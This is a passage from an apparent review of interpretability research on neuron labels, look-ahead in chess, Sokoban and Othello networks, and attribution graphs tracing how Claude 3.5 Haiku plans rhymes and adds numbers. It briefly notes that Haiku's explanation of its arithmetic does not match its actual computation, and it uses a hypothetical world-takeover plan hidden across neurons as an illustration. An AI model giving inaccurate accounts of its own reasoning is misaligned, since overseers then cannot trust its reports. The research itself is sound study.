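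In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this view. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that a method that breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations found fewer active parts in these blocks than there are neurons. On this view, Cammarata can be right about neurons while researchers still need dictionaries, or something better, for the residual stream.

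Neurons and dictionary entries may not be the best units for concepts that vary continuously. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples of curved representations, including colours in image models and the tree of life in a model of genomes. A survey could label many neurons that each respond to a different part of such a curve without anyone noticing that they belong together. If a network stores the days of the week in a circle, for example, a survey could label all seven days correctly and still miss their order.

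### Labels and the algorithm

Labelling every neuron in a network can still leave its decisions unexplained. The two neurons in the lender's network are easy to label as "spare income" and "lives in A2, A3 or A5". The network subtracts 100 points when the second neuron is active, so it refuses an applicant from A2 with £18,000 to spare. If it subtracted only 5 points, the labels would be the same, but the score would be 18 − 5 − 10 = 3 and the lender would approve the loan. The number of points subtracted is set by a weight between neurons, which a survey of the neurons alone would not record.

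Large networks make this much harder because so many neurons can act together. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and even more combinations are possible in larger groups. Nanda worries about such combinations. Hindustan Times illustrates his point with a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A reader could not detect the plan from the two neurons' labels, even though both would be correct.

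Cammarata expects the labels to help with this. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits the answers that cross it, and thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one vague concept such as deception. Modes are a step toward understanding a whole network because they record a neuron's connections as well as its meaning. But neurons occur only in the feed-forward blocks, so to follow a decision from beginning to end, researchers also have to explain what the attention blocks do.

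## Search, plans and heuristics in game-playing networks

Games are a good setting for trying to trace a network's decision from beginning to end. The rules define many concepts exactly, and chess programmers have written formulas for vaguer ones such as king safety. Strong programs can check which move is best. Researchers also know what algorithm to look for, because classical game programs choose moves by search. These programs try each legal move, each reply to it and so on, score the positions they reach, and work backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them.

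Suppose a player can capture an undefended pawn or make a quiet move. The opponent has two replies to each. After the capture, they lead to positions worth +1 and −5 to the player, and after the quiet move, to positions worth 0 and +2. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the player, so the capture is worth −5 and the quiet move 0. A search program therefore plays the quiet move, while a program with the heuristic "take undefended pawns" captures without examining any reply. A trained network could work either way or combine the two, and its moves in ordinary games may not show which.

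### Human concepts and new ones in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result. A separate search program uses both to explore lines of play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had learned human chess concepts. They trained linear probes at every block of the network and at many points in its training, for concepts ranging from passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) to mobility and the overall evaluation of a position. The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant to them. But the match was incomplete, and the probes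 made large errors on some positions.

Many of the concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed similarly. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value output from the human concepts. Material (the total worth of each side's pieces) was the best predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. As they acknowledge, these results are correlational, so they don't show that the network uses its representation of king safety when it evaluates a position.

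In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people don't already have. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play that the search program chose with lines it rejected. For each position they found a sparse vector along which activations from the chosen line scored at least as high as those from the rejected lines. The vector is meant to represent whatever led the search to choose that line.

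Such a vector is easy to find, since one of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers and each position supplies far fewer comparisons. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors, first by training an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that scored highly for a concept and checking whether it then agreed with AlphaZero more often on other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a vector only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions taken from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

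Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters did better on a second test. This suggests that the positions had something learnable in common, but the four players were compared only with their own earlier results, so practice may also have helped.

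Neither study shows that the network itself looks ahead, because AlphaZero uses a separate search program to do that. To find look-ahead inside a network, researchers have to study the network without the search program.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the engine's policy network with the search program removed. The network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, chooses a move after processing the position once, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats the 64 squares as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own activation vector in every layer. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square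 it lands on.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for them, and those that Leela itself failed, since there was no reason to expect the winning line in its activations. That left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.)

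If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. To test this, the researchers made small random changes to each puzzle's board and kept those that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then patched activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

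In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing those on whichever of 61 other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. The 61 exclude the first move's square and the square where the boards differ, since both obviously matter. The third move's square was most important in the middle layers, but the first move's square became more important towards the end.

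An attention head in layer 12, called L12H12, seems to carry information from the square of a later move to the square of the move to be played now. In the example, it would copy information from h4, where the rook will give mate, to g6, where the knight has to go now. The researchers set the one attention weight that controls this transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5. Removing the head's 4,095 other attention weights together had a much smaller effect.

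Other heads follow the way pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they took the heads for the kind of piece that made that move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where it landed. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect, so the network probably uses the matching heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

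The researchers also trained a probe, modelled on L12H12, to identify the third move from the activations. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The experiments do not show a full search, because each followed a single line of play. The selection also over-represented puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. These made up 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

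### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most kinds of puzzle. The effect was strong when the fourth move recaptured on the third move's square and the fifth went elsewhere, but barely visible when the fourth and fifth moves both landed on the same new square. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than on a random network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

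The heads were also specialised. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that moved first and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 were more important. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, no single head stood out. These differences are some evidence against Leela having one general procedure for following a line, but some of the mechanism is reusable, since Cruz also found that L12H12 helps with the fifth and seventh moves.

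Cruz then studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents both. This doesn't show how the network chooses between them. Each line could add to the score of its own first move without the network comparing their outcomes.

### When later layers override the solution

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified thousands of positions where the network finds a winning line but does not play it. They used the logit lens, which passes the activations from a middle layer directly to the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose at that point. The moves became stronger in later layers. In a tournament between the layers, the input stage had a rating of 351, layer 9 had 1055 and the complete network had 2268.

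On many puzzles, the network reached the right answer in a middle layer but gave a wrong one at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner's criteria for difficulty, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the complete network solved. To make sure the network could continue the winning line, they kept only forgotten puzzles in which it gave each later winning move a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played.

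They repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's square mattered in the middle layers, and cutting the transfer in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on the solved puzzles. The network was therefore still looking ahead in positions where it chose the wrong move.

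The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Yet when Sandmann and colleagues used the network's own value output to compare the positions after the two moves, the winning move scored higher 97.0 per cent of the time. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the network kept the correct answer until the last feed-forward block.

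To see what the later layers favoured, the researchers measured how each move $m$ changes a concept such as king safety, and averaged the changes using the probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$ that layer $\ell$ gives the moves:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 10 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a king-safety preference of −1, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a preference of +14. In Leela, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

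Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network against this preference by shifting its activations at layer 13, just before the override, in a direction that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions did not produce a comparable gain.

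The steering results support the idea that a preference for safe play causes much of the forgetting. But with the same setting, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering probably does more than stop the network from overriding solutions it had already found. It may make the network more willing to attack in general, which helps because so many puzzles require a sacrifice. The researchers have not identified the mechanism behind the preference for safe play.

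The researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that training had rewarded the safe move. Leela's policy learns to predict how often a search program visits each move. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits. The network had probably learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and applied it to unusual positions where it fails.

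A correct account of an algorithm in a network can still give a wrong prediction of the network's decision. If an early layer adds 3 points to a sacrifice's score and a later one subtracts 4, the account of the early layer is correct, but the network plays another move. Someone who predicted that Leela would always play the winning move in the two sets of difficult puzzles would be wrong in 8,648 of 32,249 cases, or 27 per cent. To predict the move, they would also need to know how much the later layers lower its score. Conversely, a wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to find the right one.

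### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

Researchers have explained more of the mechanism in a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes around a walled grid onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network has 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error, with no search program and no model of the rules. It has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer's state consists of 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square on the board.

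In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe to predict which way the network would next push a box from each square. The probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The predicted plan improved during the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles before pushing anything, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it did, so the circling seems to give it more time to compute.

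A plan could predict the network's moves without influencing them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested for influence on levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations at squares along the short route, and its vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials. In another set of levels, it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of trials.

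Random directions of similar size produced the long walk in 27.8 per cent of trials, varying widely by direction, but the long push in only 4.1 per cent. The box result is therefore clearer evidence that the plan controls the moves. Bush and colleagues also saw plans grow from both ends, and saw the network abandon a blocked route or assign a box to a different target.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the network's plan can be read directly from individual channels, without a probe. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square. They named these path channels and traced how the network fills them in. It uses kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square.

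Take a corridor of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. In a simplified "right" channel, the plan develops as follows:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kernels that detect boxes and targets first mark square 1, where the box is, and square 5, from which a push to the right would move the box onto the target. A forward kernel then extends the path from the box by copying each mark one square to the right, while a backward kernel extends it from the target by copying each mark one square to the left. The two halves meet after two updates. The target contributes a negative number on square 6, which stops the path from extending past the target.

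Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight when it can. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the extension kernels also copy along the path. This gradually erases a route that leads to a dead end, and another route can take its place.

If two routes remain, channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the stronger is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Separate long-term channels hold plans for later, which is necessary when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Finally, a few channels pick out the next step at the player's position and pass it to the output.

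To test this account, the researchers wiped the memory of selected channels at each step but left their response to the current board intact. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping 37 randomly selected path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Directly changing the box channels made the network switch to the move the researchers intended in 86.3 per cent of trials.

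The explanation is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5 per cent loss shows that channels outside the plan also contribute. How the network compares plans is also only partly clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search. They later suggested that the strength of a path's activation acts as a kind of value. But that strength doesn't reflect the path's length, even though every step reduces the network's reward. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner.

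### Board positions and narrow rules in Othello

In Othello, a player has to place a piece so that a straight line of the opponent's pieces lies between it and another of the player's own. The opponent's pieces in that line then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts which moves are legal next from the list of moves so far. It never receives the board, so it has to work out the position from the moves. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so training did not reward good play or planning ahead.

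*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white made a linear readout of the board possible. With the black and white labels, linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent, while more flexible probes had rates of 1.7 to 4.6 per cent in the deeper layers. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, linear probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of layer 4.

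A linear probe fails with the original labels, "black" and "white", if the network stores "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1. A black piece then has the value +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and a white piece has the reverse, so both average 0 and the probe can't separate them. Changing the activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions changed the network's predicted moves, which shows that it uses this representation.

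The network then has to turn the board into a list of legal moves, and many of its neurons appear to do this with narrow rules. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of each square, the latest move and the pieces that move flipped, whereas VIPER's trees copied a whole policy. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule requires one square to be empty, the next one on a diagonal to be "yours" and the one after that to be "mine", which makes a move to the empty square legal.

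A tree fitted to a neuron only approximates it, so the researchers also tested the neurons directly. They chose a square and a pattern that makes a move there legal, then switched off the neurons whose trees responded to that pattern. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases when the chosen pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76 per cent when a different pattern did. The neurons clearly help the network use the pattern that their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the cases with the chosen pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

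A bag of narrow heuristics can amount to a correct algorithm. In Othello, a move to an empty corner can trap a line of one to six pieces in any of three directions, so exactly 18 patterns make the move legal. A network with a neuron for each pattern would get every corner move right.

### Whether "search or heuristics" is the right question

The Sokoban network shows why search and heuristics don't exclude each other. Each of its kernels applies a simple local heuristic, such as "if the path reaches this square, extend it to the next one". Repeated many times, these heuristics produce a plan for the whole board, and the path channels show something close to a search. Classical chess programs also combine the two, since they search through lines of play and use heuristics to score the position at the end of each line. In Leela, look-ahead and a preference for safety both affect the same move.

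It is more useful to ask what a network computes about the future and how its choice depends on the result. Performance on unfamiliar problems is part of the evidence. The Sokoban network trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of its extension kernels by 1.4, it solved a level 40 squares wide, which it could not have done by relying on memorised routes.

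The rival explanation for Leela is that the network recognises a familiar pattern, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate, and that its activation on h4 is part of that pattern. Adding a black bishop that can capture on h4 would only partly test this, because the network might have learned an exception for bishops. A better test would use combinations of pieces and squares that never occurred in training, and check whether the same heads still carry information about the later move's consequences back to the first move.

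Researchers could test whether a network searches by changing its internal estimates of the opponent's replies. In the example at the start of this section, the replies to the capture were worth +1 and −5, and the quiet move was worth 0. If the researchers raise the +1 to +10, a searching network should still play the quiet move, because the opponent would choose the reply worth −5. If they instead raise the −5 to +3, the capture becomes worth +1 and the network should switch to it. A network that added up the values of the replies would switch in both cases.

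Nobody can yet run this experiment on Leela, because researchers have not found where it represents the value of a reply. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations. But neither he nor Jenner and colleagues found that patching the squares of those moves had much direct effect, except where the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. It would be better to look at positions where the opponent has two plausible replies and the right first move depends on which is stronger.

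## Tracing how language models reach an answer

Researchers who patched Leela's activations knew which square to try because each puzzle came with a known best sequence of moves. They have no comparable guide to the concepts behind a language model's next word. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it might use any of thousands of intermediate concepts, or none. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which lay out the steps behind one output token on one prompt without requiring researchers to choose the concepts in advance.

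### From a prompt to a graph

Feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle to tracing these steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so circuits traced through these blocks can become too large to follow. They replace the block with a transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input using only a few features at a time. This differs from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a single set of activations.

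In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the predicted output of the block,

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

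JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

Substituting the transcoder for all of a model's feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. That is too low to explain the original, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run. These corrections make the replacement's output on that prompt exactly match the original's, so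 the match is not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is easy to calculate. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, the edge between them in the graph is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, from a "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and from an error node that adds 0.3. The edges are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and the total input is 3.5.

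Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20 per cent. The researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into supernodes. When the model completes an acronym, for example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts can form one supernode, because only the word's first letter, D, matters there.

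The finished graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers suppress or activate a supernode in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Two steps to a state capital

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". The graph contains both a memorised link between the two cities and a longer route in which the model first works out the state. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

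Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles the later J-space experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant", but the graph also traces what activated the "Texas" features.

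### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also prompted Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the new line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

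The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", they promote features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into the model as it completed a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. With "green" injected after a first line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green", which did not rhyme.

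Steering towards "green" in the carrot couplet worked only at the line-break token, which is good evidence that the model had stored its choice there. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, only 95 fits both.

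Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The final 8 would fit 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the longer prompt and found the same features active. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

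The digit path relies on what the researchers call lookup table features, each of which responds to particular combinations of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues show why some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. A feature adds up a contribution $g(a)$ from the first number and $h(b)$ from the second, and is active if the total exceeds its threshold, which we can set at zero. The totals must then satisfy

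$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].$$

Suppose a feature adds a score for the first number to a score for the second, and is active when the total is positive. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four scores. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, at least one of the other two totals must also be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. A model therefore can't get from the two numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in a single step of this kind.

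The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also responds outside explicit sums, including in astronomical tables and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, which is 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model is adding the final digits.

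### Heuristics, rotations and parallel paths

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a different account of how language models add. They studied two sizes of Llama 3 along with Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that all four use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules whose effects add up. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feed-forward blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

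Nikankin and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour their circuit explains by replacing everything outside it with average activations and recording the score of the correct answer. The circuit scored 0.96 across the four basic operations, on a scale where 0 means every component is averaged and 1 is the complete model. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for a high score. The test used only problems the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

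The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a heuristic. They counted a match when the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those its heuristic covered, so a matched neuron could still respond to many prompts that its heuristic didn't cover.

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent numbers and, according to Ameisen and colleagues, found small subspaces of the activations that track a number's size and its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. Models kept much of their performance when the pair preserved only these subspaces. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account resembles the clock algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition, which adds numbers as angles on a circle. On a circle divided into ten, for example, the angles for 6 and 9 add up to the angle for 5.

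These accounts overlap, despite their different names. A number's remainder modulo 10 is its final digit, so a rotation on this circle and Haiku's digit path give the same result. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activation is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers and is cut off below a threshold. Kantamneni and Tegmark described neurons this way, and Ameisen and colleagues regard their own paths as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

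One remaining difference is that Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which waves don't describe well. It is also unclear whether a model adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 gets the final 5 by a rule that works for every pair of digits, such as a rotation, or by separate entries for different pairs. The transcoder produced separate entries, but its training rewards dividing a computation into features that are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this division may not be the simplest.

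The evidence also varies in breadth. Nikankin and colleagues' score comes from a sample of problems in each of the four operations, while the interventions on Haiku's two paths cover a single sum. Ameisen and colleagues partly address this by examining the weights between features active across the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of these connections made sense, and they followed the same pattern as the graph for 36 + 59.

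### One prompt at a time

That check was possible because researchers can try every sum in the range. For most prompts, a graph doesn't show whether the model uses the same path on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature with that sort of label worked only in some contexts, so two graphs with identical labels may contain different features.

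The graphs also don't explain attention. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

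Error nodes also leave gaps because they have no inputs, so anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop there. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer came from words in the prompt, and the other 39 per cent started at error nodes. The problem can be far worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led Haiku to refuse.

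Even the parts of a graph without errors may not match the original model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed an activation in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of them come from the transcoder's design. A version with separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other, while the cross-layer version merged these steps. The merged graph is easier to read, but it would be inaccurate if the original model does go through those steps.

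Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect. They treat the graphs as hypotheses and rely most on interventions that change the model's output. Effects on intermediate features are sometimes weaker evidence, because the way the researchers hold activations fixed can guarantee that these effects match the graph.

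In 2025 Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open models, so outsiders can now repeat this kind of work without access to Claude. The same year, Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Ameisen and colleagues propose tracing each attention pattern to pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, although the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Tracing circuits through neurons, as Arora and colleagues have done, would avoid the transcoder's reconstruction errors.

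### Planning in other models

The open tools also let researchers check whether other models plan as Haiku did. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

Their simplest test was whether a model writes "a" or "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article depends on the next word, "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it should. The two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely in models that had wrongly written "a".

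Most of the "accountant" features' effect went through intermediate features, including ones for saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen showed this by boosting the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed, which made the effect much weaker. If the features had worked simply by pointing in a similar direction to the token "an", the effect would have stayed about as strong.

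Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the words of the original line did. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for that position direct attention back to the first line, which supplies the rhyming sound.

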